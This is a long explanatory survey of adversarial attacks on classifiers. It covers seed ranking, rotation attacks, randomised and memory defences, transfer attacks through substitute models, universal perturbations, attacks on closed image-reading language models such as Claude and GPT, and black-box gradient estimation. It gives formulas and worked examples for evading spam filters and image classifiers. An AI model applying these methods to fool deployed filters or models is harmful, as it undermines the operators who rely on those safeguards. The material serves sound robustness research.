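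The main comparison covered a standard ImageNet classifier and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Without ranking, the attacker took seeds in random order and attacked each until the attack succeeded or reached its query limit. The last column shows results for the best possible order, which an attacker could follow only by knowing beforehand how many queries each seed would need.

| Successes wanted | Random order | Ranked | Best possible order |
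|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 from 100 seeds | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 10 from 100 seeds | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 from 1,000 seeds | 24,054 | 20 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 from 1,000 seeds | 251,917 | 826 | 108 |

Ranking saved 72% of the queries needed for ten successes from 100 ImageNet seeds. This attacker was only partly indiscriminate. It could use any seed, but it had to make the classifier give each image the label originally assigned the lowest probability, which is much harder than causing any mistake. The CIFAR-10 attacker accepted any wrong label and needed about two queries per success.

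The ranking accounts for only a small part of the CIFAR-10 saving. When Suya and colleagues submitted one example per seed in random order, with no long searches, the first ten successes took about 101 queries. Most of the drop from 24,054 queries therefore came from trying one example for every seed before starting any long search. The ranking then reduced the count from 101 to 20.

Ranking also worked badly on ImageNet without the substitute models. An attacker who started from the original photographs and ranked them only by the target's scores needed 32,490 queries to get the first success, compared with 22,178 when attacking them in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that the classifier had fitted natural photographs so closely that its scores on them poorly predicted how easily an attacker could change the label.

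### Changes that anyone can see

The attackers in these experiments could make only small changes to each image. Most indiscriminate attackers have more freedom, and Gilmer and colleagues tested two crude attacks that use it on a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard collection. Aleksander Madry's group had trained the classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, but none had succeeded by mid-2018.

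One attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. A person could still read the digit, but the classifier made its first mistake after a median of six queries. The attacker needed no access to the model's weights, architecture or training data.

The other attack left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit and changed the rest freely. The classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%. No sensible perturbation budget would include changes this large, because it would also allow one digit to turn into another. Gilmer and colleagues had expected the classifier to fail, because Madry's group had not trained it for this kind of change. But a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the limit that a defender trained for.

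Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height, the kind of change people make by accident when they take photos with a phone. They measured accuracy on one random transformation of each image, on ten separate random ones, and on a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift. In the last two cases, they counted an image as correct only if the classifier got every version right.

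| Classifier | Unaltered | One random version | Ten random versions | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99% | 94% | 73% | 26% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 99% | 88% | 51% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 93% | 61% | 20% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80% | 58% | 19% | 6% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 76% | 63% | 48% | 31% |

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made the classifier considerably more vulnerable to them. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with small pixel changes, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone, which suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

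Ten random tries also did better than a search that used the model's gradients, which requires full access to the model. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier was still 63% accurate after 200 gradient steps, but only 20% accurate after ten random tries. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle or shift changes, so a search that follows the gradient tends to stop at a low peak. Cropping was not the main cause of the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole photograph in view, accuracy against the grid was still only 7%.

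Training can remove some of this weakness. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random versions of each training image, trained on the one with the highest loss, and at test time took a majority vote over several random transformations of the input. Accuracy against the grid rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. These figures are still averages over starting images. On CIFAR-10, nearly one photograph in five had a rotation or shift that fooled the classifier, so an attacker free to choose the photograph would soon find a vulnerable one.

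### Fewer mistakes, or mistakes that don't last?

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that defenders should reduce errors in general. They recommend assuming that a higher test error makes a system less secure, and argue that a classifier that is wrong on a larger share of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. They suggest testing accuracy on images altered in many ways, including some that the designers kept out of training. If errors on such images are common, an attacker who applies random changes will eventually succeed, so reducing these errors is a necessary step against more sophisticated attackers too.

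Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part, and the paper includes his dissent. He argued that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. His example is an attack that uses the gradient to compute a single altered version of each seed. These points take up no volume in the space of inputs, yet an undefended model gets most of them wrong. He also thought defenders should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison on ImageNet, a defence that reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker.

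Goodfellow went further in 2019, arguing that any fixed model that makes errors is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point. The formula supports his argument when the attacker has many submissions. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% lengthens the average wait from 50 tries to 500, but an attacker with 10,000 submissions is still almost certain to succeed. Reducing errors helps much more when the attacker has few submissions. With only 20, the chance of finding a mistake falls from 33% to 4%. The choice between the two remedies therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the operator can't prevent.

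### Random answers

An obvious way to stop an attacker from repeating a mistake is to make the classifier's answers unpredictable. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said that, between two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer one that "does not repeatedly make the same mistake on the same input". By 2019 he had concluded that randomness wasn't enough if the probabilities stayed fixed.

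Suppose the model draws its label at random each time, with fixed probabilities for each input. The first mistake may then be a fluke, so the attacker has to count how often each input fails. But if the right label is not the most probable one for some input, the right label's probability is below one half, and repeating that input causes an error more than half the time. The defender can avoid this only if the most probable label is right for every input, and in that case a model that always gave the most probable label would make no mistakes.

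Random answers help an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly and needs it to succeed only once. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this advantage the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who pester their parents. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ each time, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$.

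The fraudster has one letter, and the filter stops 95% of such letters. If the filter is deterministic, sending the same letter again won't change the result. If it instead stops every letter with probability 0.95, a fraudster who sends 14 copies will probably get one through. The bulk seller would rather face the deterministic filter, because it takes about 20 tries to find a version that always passes. Against the random filter, only 5% of the seller's copies would arrive, as long as no version did better than the rest.

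Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attacks on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise every time. As the attacker made more attempts on CIFAR-10 images, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

They also argue that randomness adds little against an attacker with full access, but their results are mixed. One defence, which cleans up noisy images with an image generator, had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise each time and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three patterns recovered the lost accuracy, so the defence needed only a little variation.

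Random answers can also mislead an attacker who is still exploring, but Lowd and Meek pointed out that the attacker can get around this by repeating queries. In an experiment in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker sent each exploratory input several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers, which raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%.

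*ADS-C* (2026) avoids fresh randomness altogether because of the same weakness. It protects a classifier from people who try to copy it by training on its answers, and does so by altering those answers slightly. The alteration depends only on the input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. In one version, some inputs get the wrong label every time. *ADS-C* considers this acceptable, partly because a copier could identify those inputs only by seeing the unaltered answers. That reasoning doesn't extend to the test set attack, because a spammer knows that a message is spam without consulting the filter and would benefit from a permanent list of messages that it gets wrong.

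### Abstention and memory

A classifier that can decline to answer will avoid some of its mistakes. Abstaining on nine out of ten of the inputs it would otherwise get wrong would reduce $r$ from 2% to 0.2%, which brings only the limited benefit already calculated. Goodfellow points out that the attacker can still repeat any mistake that remains.

He demonstrates a better defence with a classifier that stores every input it has seen and abstains when one is repeated. The attacker then gains nothing from repetition and can do no better than $r$, the error rate on fresh inputs. A spam filter could treat each abstention as spam. If the classifier must give an answer, it can choose a random label for repeated inputs. This is useful when there are many labels, but a two-label filter would let through half the repeats.

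Goodfellow uses this to illustrate that a changing defence can beat any fixed one, but he thinks it is impractical. Legitimate users also repeat inputs, for example when two people receive the same email and the filter checks both copies. If the attacker alters each copy slightly, the defender has to reject near matches as well.

The experiments on visible changes suggest that exact memory would still let many attacks succeed. A single random rotation and shift caused the standard CIFAR-10 classifier to mislabel 39% of photographs, and every new angle produces an input the classifier has never seen. The attacker would therefore succeed 39% of the time, compared with the 7% error rate on unaltered photographs. An attacker with a copy of the model can do even better by collecting mistakes in advance and using each one once. At an error rate of 2%, screening 500,000 ordinary inputs offline would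 yield about 10,000 different mistakes, enough to cause an error on every submission.

### Models that keep changing

Goodfellow's larger proposal is a model that keeps changing its decisions after deployment, so that a mistake that worked yesterday may not work today. Lowd and Meek had similarly found that frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked for spam filters. The changes would have to come quickly. Suppose a classifier with a 2% error rate could replace all its mistakes with new ones at regular intervals. If it did so after every 100 submissions, an attacker who kept repeating the first mistake found would still succeed on more than half of them. Changing after every ten submissions would reduce that to about 10%.

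Such rapid change is risky because engineers cannot freeze the model and test exactly what they will deploy. Goodfellow conceded that nobody could yet verify in advance that a training method would keep producing reliable updates. A changing model must also stay accurate for its ordinary users, which limits how far it can move its decision boundary. He therefore expected it to need other measures too, such as abstaining near the boundary, asking people to label suspicious inputs and limiting each user's queries. He suspected that any one of these might show no benefit until the others were in place.

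Switching at random between a few fixed models is a weaker form of the same idea. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises an earlier scheme that picked one of three to six models for each input, because an attacker who knows the candidates may be able to build a single input that fools them all. It proposes that each device generate its own set of models and use them together to resist and detect attacks. This makes it harder to prepare an attack in advance, but the test set attack needs no preparation. Replacing the models won't stop an attacker from using an ordinary input so ambiguous or unusual that every new model gets it wrong.

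## Can an attack built on one model fool another?

If two models make the same mistakes, an attacker can find a mistake in one and use it against the other. In this transfer attack, the attacker first obtains a substitute model, either by downloading one that does a similar job or by training one. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to compute an adversarial example and submits it to the target. In the "one-shot" version studied in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), the attacker gets no feedback from the target and so cannot adjust the example.

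The simplest recipe for the second step is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It changes the seed $x$ in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the substitute's loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. Every pixel therefore moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues later replaced the single step with several smaller ones, which gave better results according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Starting from $x_0 = x$, the attacker repeats

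$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the steps instead of adding them.

The substitute doesn't have to be a close copy of the target. Take two linear classifiers that use the same five features with different weights:

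| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Hidden target | +2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +3 |

Each classifier labels an input harmful if its score is at least 0. Suppose a harmful input scores 0.5 on the substitute and 0.6 on the target. The attacker changes every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the substitute's score, which falls by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.9. The same change lowers the target's score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 − 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.7, so both classifiers now label the input harmless. The attack worked even though all the substitute's weights differ from the target's and one has the opposite sign.

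Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a "relatively large fraction" of the adversarial examples they computed on one network also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or different starting weights. Many also fooled networks trained on separate data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that models which misclassify the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label.

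### Buying labels from the target

Goodfellow pointed out in his 2018 lecture that an attacker who trains a substitute on their own data relies partly on luck. Training the substitute to imitate the target's answers lets the attacker improve the odds with more effort. Biggio and colleagues had trained substitutes this way for PDF detectors, but with files from the same collection as the training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker can generate most of the data.

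Their attacker has label-only access and starts with a small set of inputs of roughly the right kind, such as ten images of each digit. The attacker submits these to the target, records the labels and trains a substitute on them. The attacker then makes a new image from each old one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_\ell(x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the label the target gave to $x$, $F_\ell$ is the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set and repeats the process. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output is changing, where a label from the target should be most informative. When Papernot and colleagues instead chose query points by adding random noise, the substitutes failed to learn.

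The set doubles in every round, so $n$ starting images require $n \cdot 2^\rho$ labels after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 images and six rounds, the attacker needs 6,400 labels. The attacker can save queries by letting the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then adding only $\kappa$ new images per round, which brings the total to $n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds require 2,000 labels, and ten rounds require 3,600 instead of 102,400. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds made the substitute a better copy.

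Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that trained a classifier on a customer's data and answered queries without revealing the model. They uploaded the MNIST digits, let each company's software choose and train the model, and then attacked it using only the labels it returned. They made the adversarial examples by changing each pixel of MNIST's 10,000 test images by 0.3.

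| Service | Errors on ordinary digits | Substitute | Labels bought | Errors on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 5% | Neural network, from 150 MNIST images | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 5% | Neural network, from 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 8% | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 8% | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | 8% | Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 97.72% |

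The figure of 9,600 comes from applying the doubling rule to 150 images. For the second row, Papernot and colleagues drew the starting digits on a laptop trackpad to test whether the attack needed images from the same source as the training data. Its success rate fell by only a few percentage points.

The substitutes were mediocre classifiers. The two used against MetaMind labelled 81% and 67% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 95% for MetaMind. In another experiment, with German traffic signs, examples from a substitute that was 60% accurate transferred as well as, or better than, those from two that were 71% accurate. As in the five-feature example, a substitute can misclassify many inputs and still give the attacker a useful direction in which to change an input. But it helps if the substitute is the same type of model as the target. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service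 used a form of logistic regression, and with 800 labels, examples from a logistic regression substitute fooled it 96% of the time, compared with 87% for those from a neural network.

These experiments made the target unusually easy to imitate. Classifying handwritten digits is a simple task, and 0.3 is nearly a third of the full range of brightness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, also noted that Papernot's group controlled the training and test data, even though the companies controlled the models.

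### Getting the label the attacker wants

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, using five downloaded classifiers: three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, computed adversarial examples on one model and tried them on the other four. The second model mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the examples, depending on the pair of models. When Liu and colleagues chose a wrong label in advance, the second model gave that label at most 4% of the time.

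An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the region where the model labels it correctly, and Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries of this region roughly coincide across models. A targeted attack has to push the image into the region for one particular label, and the locations of those regions differ more between models. Many labels may also have no region near the image. Liu and colleagues mapped a two-dimensional slice of the input space around a photograph of an anemone fish, with the gradient of VGG-16 as one of its directions. No model gave more than 21 different labels in the slice, so on any one model, a targeted attack confined to the slice would fail for at least 979 of the 1,000 labels.

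The attack on MetaMind had a similar limit. As the changes grew larger, the service labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8. The attack therefore worked very well for causing any error, but would usually have failed if the attacker needed the label to be 7.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to attack several substitutes at once, on the theory that an image that fools many models in the same way is more likely to fool another. If $p_i(y^*\mid x')$ is the probability that substitute $i$ gives to the wanted label $y^*$, the attacker minimises

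$$-\ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(y^*\mid x')\Big) + \lambda\,d(x,x')$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, $d$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ here sets the weight given to that size. In the experiments the weights $\alpha_i$ were equal and $\lambda$ was zero, so the step size and the number of steps limited the change. Liu and colleagues held out each of the five models in turn as the hidden target and used the other four as substitutes. The table compares the results with those from the best single substitute.

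| Hidden target | Any error, best single substitute | Any error, four substitutes | Chosen label, best single substitute | Chosen label, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The targeted attack made larger changes with four substitutes than with one, but that doesn't fully explain why its chosen labels transferred better. When Liu and colleagues allowed larger changes with one substitute, the chosen labels still didn't transfer. Similarity between the models probably contributed. Each ResNet had two other ResNets among its four substitutes, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar model among theirs and were the hardest to make give the chosen label.

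Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% got a label close to the target label. For images computed on four substitute models, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye whether labels were related.

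Even a 2% success rate may be enough for an indiscriminate attacker who has many images and needs only one to receive the chosen label. At that rate, the attacker would need about 50 submissions on average, compared with five or six at 18%. The ranking method of Suya and colleagues, described above, reduces this number by first submitting the images that fool the most substitutes.

### Momentum and varied inputs

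Taking more steps makes an attack much stronger against the substitute but can make it transfer less well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. Most of their untargeted tests used the same 1,000 images, substitute (ResNet-50) and budget (16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255). The one-step attack fooled the substitute 49% of the time and another model, VGG-16, 55%. Ten smaller steps fooled the substitute almost every time but VGG-16 only 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits quirks of the substitute that other models don't share.

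Momentum reduces the problem by carrying over part of the earlier gradients into each new step:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}$$

The attacker follows the sign of $g_{t+1}$ instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The constant $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, stops a single large gradient from dominating. The resulting direction is steadier and depends less on the substitute's behaviour at any one point.

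Input variation has a similar purpose. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes the image and pads its edges. The adversarial change then has to work on many versions of the picture, so it can't depend on how the substitute model processes one exact arrangement of pixels.

The table shows the percentage of images that each model misclassified. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another.

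| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps, momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 41.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines many transformations with random perturbations. An attack built on a single convolutional network can now fool a transformer nine times out of ten, when any wrong label counts as success.

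The last column is harder to interpret. The first four attacks differ greatly in strength, yet the adversarially trained model's error rate stays close to 40%. The success rate counts every wrong label, so many of these errors may have been present before the attack.

Attacking several substitutes still helps under these conditions, but mainly for causing untargeted errors. A momentum attack built on four convolutional networks raised ViT's error rate from 14.5% to 32.2%. The targeted version produced its chosen label less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers tested. Newer targeted methods do better. L2T, the best on average, learns during the attack which combinations of transformations to use, and it produced the chosen label on ViT 41.5% of the time. On the adversarially trained model, its success rate was only 0.2%, compared with 45.2% for OPS.

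### One change for every image

The attacks so far compute a new change for every seed. A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a model misclassify most of the images to which an attacker adds it. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

The maximum is now outside the average because the attacker has to choose $\delta$ before knowing the image. The resulting failure rate cannot exceed the rate for changes chosen separately for each image at the same budget. But the attacker computes $\delta$ only once, for example by following the gradient of the loss averaged over many images, and can then add it to any new image.

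Spammers had used something similar for years: a fixed list of good words that they could add to every message. Lowd and Meek's best list against naive Bayes also worked against their maximum entropy filter, but it took more than six times as many words.

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated universal perturbations for image classifiers, which are single changes that can cause errors on many different images. According to Liu and colleagues, each ImageNet model in that study had one, and images altered with it could also fool other models. The tests covered only untargeted errors, so they don't show that one change can make many models give a label the attacker chose.

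In a later approach, the attacker trains a second neural network, called a generator, to produce a suitable change for each image instead of applying the same change to all of them. This still takes little computation per image. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best generator caused errors on more than 98% of images for each of four convolutional networks and on 53.5% for ViT.

### Closed models that read images

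Recent transfer attacks often target commercial language models that accept pictures, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These are not strictly classifiers, because they answer in free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Researchers typically ask the model to describe an altered picture and check whether the description fits a different picture that the attacker chose.

The substitutes are usually open image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into lists of numbers representing its content. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, alter a source picture until several encoders represent it much like the target picture. Their method compares the two pictures as a whole and patch by patch, giving less weight to patches that have no good match. It also varies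 brightness and colour balance during the search, for the same reason that earlier attacks varied size. Jia and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

Success rates against closed models in 2026 papers range from zero to about three in four. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7 for its own method. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older methods scored 0.0% on six GPT, Claude and Gemini models. That test counted an attack as successful only if its similarity score reached 0.9, a strict threshold. But the older methods' average scores were between 0.02 and 0.06, so a somewhat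 lower threshold would hardly have helped them.

It isn't clear that newer models resist these attacks better. The Claude figures suggest they may not. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that GPT-5 series models were more robust than GPT-4.1 series models, but its attacker had an easier task. The attacker altered both a picture and its caption, and the model had to say whether the two matched, so the attacker needed only a wrong answer, not a particular description.

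### Why published rates are hard to compare

The perturbation budget accounts for some of the largest differences. Papernot and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 77 on the scale from 0 to 255 and nearly five times the budget of 16 that Wang and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues measured a root mean square change per pixel of about 30 for the targeted attack with four substitutes, while a budget of 16 per pixel would limit that figure to 16. They also found that very small changes, with a root mean square below 2, could fool the substitute but transferred poorly.

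*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that large budgets and untargeted goals both inflate transfer rates, because a sufficiently distorted image may cause an error in almost any model. It recommends a budget of 4 for untargeted tests and 16 for targeted ones. In its experiments, most targeted attacks with a budget of 4 had success rates close to 0%.

An attack can also look more general than it is if it is tested only on similar architectures. In Wang and colleagues' tests, momentum alone fooled VGG-16 four times as often as it fooled ViT, a gap that wouldn't appear in a study of only convolutional targets. But examples don't always transfer best between similar architectures. Liu and colleagues' untargeted examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those from the two larger ResNets did.

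Most of these experiments also use substitutes and targets trained on the same images. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tested attacks on classifiers trained on other collections, with a budget of 10. Using four substitutes instead of one made the attacks considerably stronger here too, but the damage depended heavily on the target's subject matter. Against the paper's basic attack with four substitutes, a classifier of bird species was still right 29% of the time, and a classifier of street-view house numbers 86% of the time.

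Researchers also don't always count successes the same way. *Shared Vulnerabilities* uses only inputs that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Wang and colleagues include the substitute itself, which the attack nearly always fools, in the overall averages in their tables. They also warn that some studies test adversarial images with unrounded pixel values, although a real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds them.

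Researchers don't always compare new attacks with the strongest existing ones. When Wang and colleagues tested attacks under the same conditions, two newer gradient-based attacks had average success rates of 36% and 40%, while an older gradient-based attack averaged 53%.

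## How can an attacker find a mistake from the answers alone?

A transfer attack works only if the substitute and the target share a mistake. An attacker who can query the target may not need a substitute, because the answers show which changes bring an input closer to the decision boundary. An attacker who sees scores starts from the seed and makes changes that lower the correct label's score. An attacker who sees only labels usually starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the seed.

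### One input number at a time

An attacker with score access can measure the gradient one entry at a time, by raising one input number slightly, lowering it by the same amount and comparing the two answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated each entry of the gradient as

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $f$ is the loss, $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number, and $h$ is a small constant. The name stands for "zeroth order optimization", a search that uses only the values of a function and never its gradient.

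Suppose a hidden spam filter computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ from three features and returns only the score $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The seed is (1, 2, 2), which has $z = 1$ and $p = 0.731$, so the filter labels it spam. The attacker wants to lower $p$ and measures its gradient with $h = 0.1$:

| Feature | Score after adding 0.1 | Score after subtracting 0.1 | Estimated entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7685 | 0.6900 | +0.393 |
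| 2 | 0.7109 | 0.7503 | −0.197 |
| 3 | 0.7408 | 0.7211 | +0.098 |

These estimates match the true gradient to three decimal places. The attacker moves each feature by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, which gives (0.7, 2.3, 1.7). A seventh query returns 0.49, so the filter now labels the message legitimate.

The same method needs many queries on photographs. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Estimating one full gradient would require 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. To reduce this, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues updated only 128 numbers at a time, which requires 256 queries per update. They also searched for a coarse change of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the photograph, which left 3,072 numbers to adjust.

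Their attack looked for the smallest change that causes an error. For an untargeted error it minimised

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big\{\ln p_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y}\ln p_k(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

where $x_0$ is the seed, $y$ is its true label and $p_k(x)$ is the score for label $k$. The second term falls to zero once some other label scores as high as the correct one, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. The logarithms help because a well-trained network often gives almost all the probability to one label, which hides the differences among the rest.

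On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO caused an error 88.9% of the time, using at most 384,000 queries per photograph. A white-box attack succeeded every time and made changes about a third as large. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, ZOO produced a chosen wrong label in 96.8% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the better of two attacks transferred from a trained substitute.

Some photographs took far more work. Even an untargeted attack on the coarse grid failed on one picture of a bagel. To get the classifier to label it a grand piano, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues refined the grid in two stages and concentrated on the regions where earlier changes had been largest. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement, it had still failed after 20,000 iterations.

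### Random directions

An attacker can also change every number at once, in a random direction, and see what happens to the score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, took this approach from natural evolution strategies, a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. Their estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

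where $P$ is the score of the label that the attacker wants to raise or lower. Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial step. Each direction takes two queries. The attacker multiplies the direction by the rate at which the score changed along it and averages the results.

For the same three-feature filter, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and the random direction (0.8, −0.5, 1.1), the two scores are 0.780 and 0.676. The rate of change is therefore 0.104/0.2 = 0.52, and the estimate is 0.52 times the direction, or (0.42, −0.26, 0.57). The signs are right, but the third entry is far too large. Other directions give different errors, which cancel in the average. This happens because, for small steps, the rate along $u$ is $g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the true gradient, and the average of $(g\cdot u)\,u$ over all random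 directions is exactly $g$.

Random directions don't save any queries when there are only three features, because six queries already give the whole gradient. But suppose the input has 268,203 numbers and the attacker can make 200 queries for each step. Measuring one number at a time takes two queries per number, so the attacker can measure and move only 100 of them. A hundred random directions give a very poor estimate of any single entry of the gradient, but the estimated sign is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and the attacker can move all 268,203 numbers. If the score is nearly linear nearby and the gradient is spread evenly over the picture, this changes the score about 50 times as much as moving 100 numbers by the same amount.

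Ilyas and colleagues report that their method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimators such as ZOO. But ZOO tried to minimize the L2 norm of the change, whereas their method only had to keep the change within an L-infinity budget, which suits an attack that changes every pixel at once.

If a service lists scores for only the top few labels, the label the attacker wants may be missing. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture that already has that label and move it toward the seed, the picture they want misclassified. Each round brings every pixel as close to the seed as possible while keeping the label on the list, then uses estimated gradients to raise the label's score. The attack repeats these rounds until the picture is within the allowed distance of the seed.

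### Keeping whatever helps

An attacker can lower the correct label's score without estimating a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, which picks a direction at random, takes a small step along it and keeps the step if the score falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it moves on to another direction.

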